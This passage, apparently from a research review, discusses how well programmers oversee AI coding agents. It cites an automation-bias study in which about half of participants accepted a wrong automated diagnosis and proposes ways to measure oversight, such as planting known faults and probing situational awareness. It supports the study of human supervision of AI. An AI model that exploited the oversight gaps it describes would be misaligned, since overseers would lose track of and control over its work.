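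Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which participants used an automated aid to diagnose faults while doing other tasks. About half of them followed a wrong diagnosis. Because the researchers knew when the aid was wrong, this is direct evidence that people accept bad advice from automation, which an approval rate can't provide. It doesn't establish that the other tasks caused participants to accept the wrong diagnosis.

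Neither He and colleagues nor Anthropic identified control modes. A programmer who turns on automatic approval might be in strategic control, with a plan to inspect the result at three important points, or in opportunistic control, responding to whichever agent sends the next request. Both would produce the same approval record. To distinguish the two modes, researchers could ask programmers beforehand what they intend to check, randomly assign how many agents each one supervises, and plant known faults in the agents' work.

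Researchers could also borrow a measure from drone research. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, gave pilots increasing numbers of drones, asked where particular ones were, and timed how long the pilots took to look at them. Researchers could similarly ask a programmer who supervises several AI agents which one is changing the payment code. The answer would help show whether someone who rarely interrupts the agents is following their work or has lost track of it.
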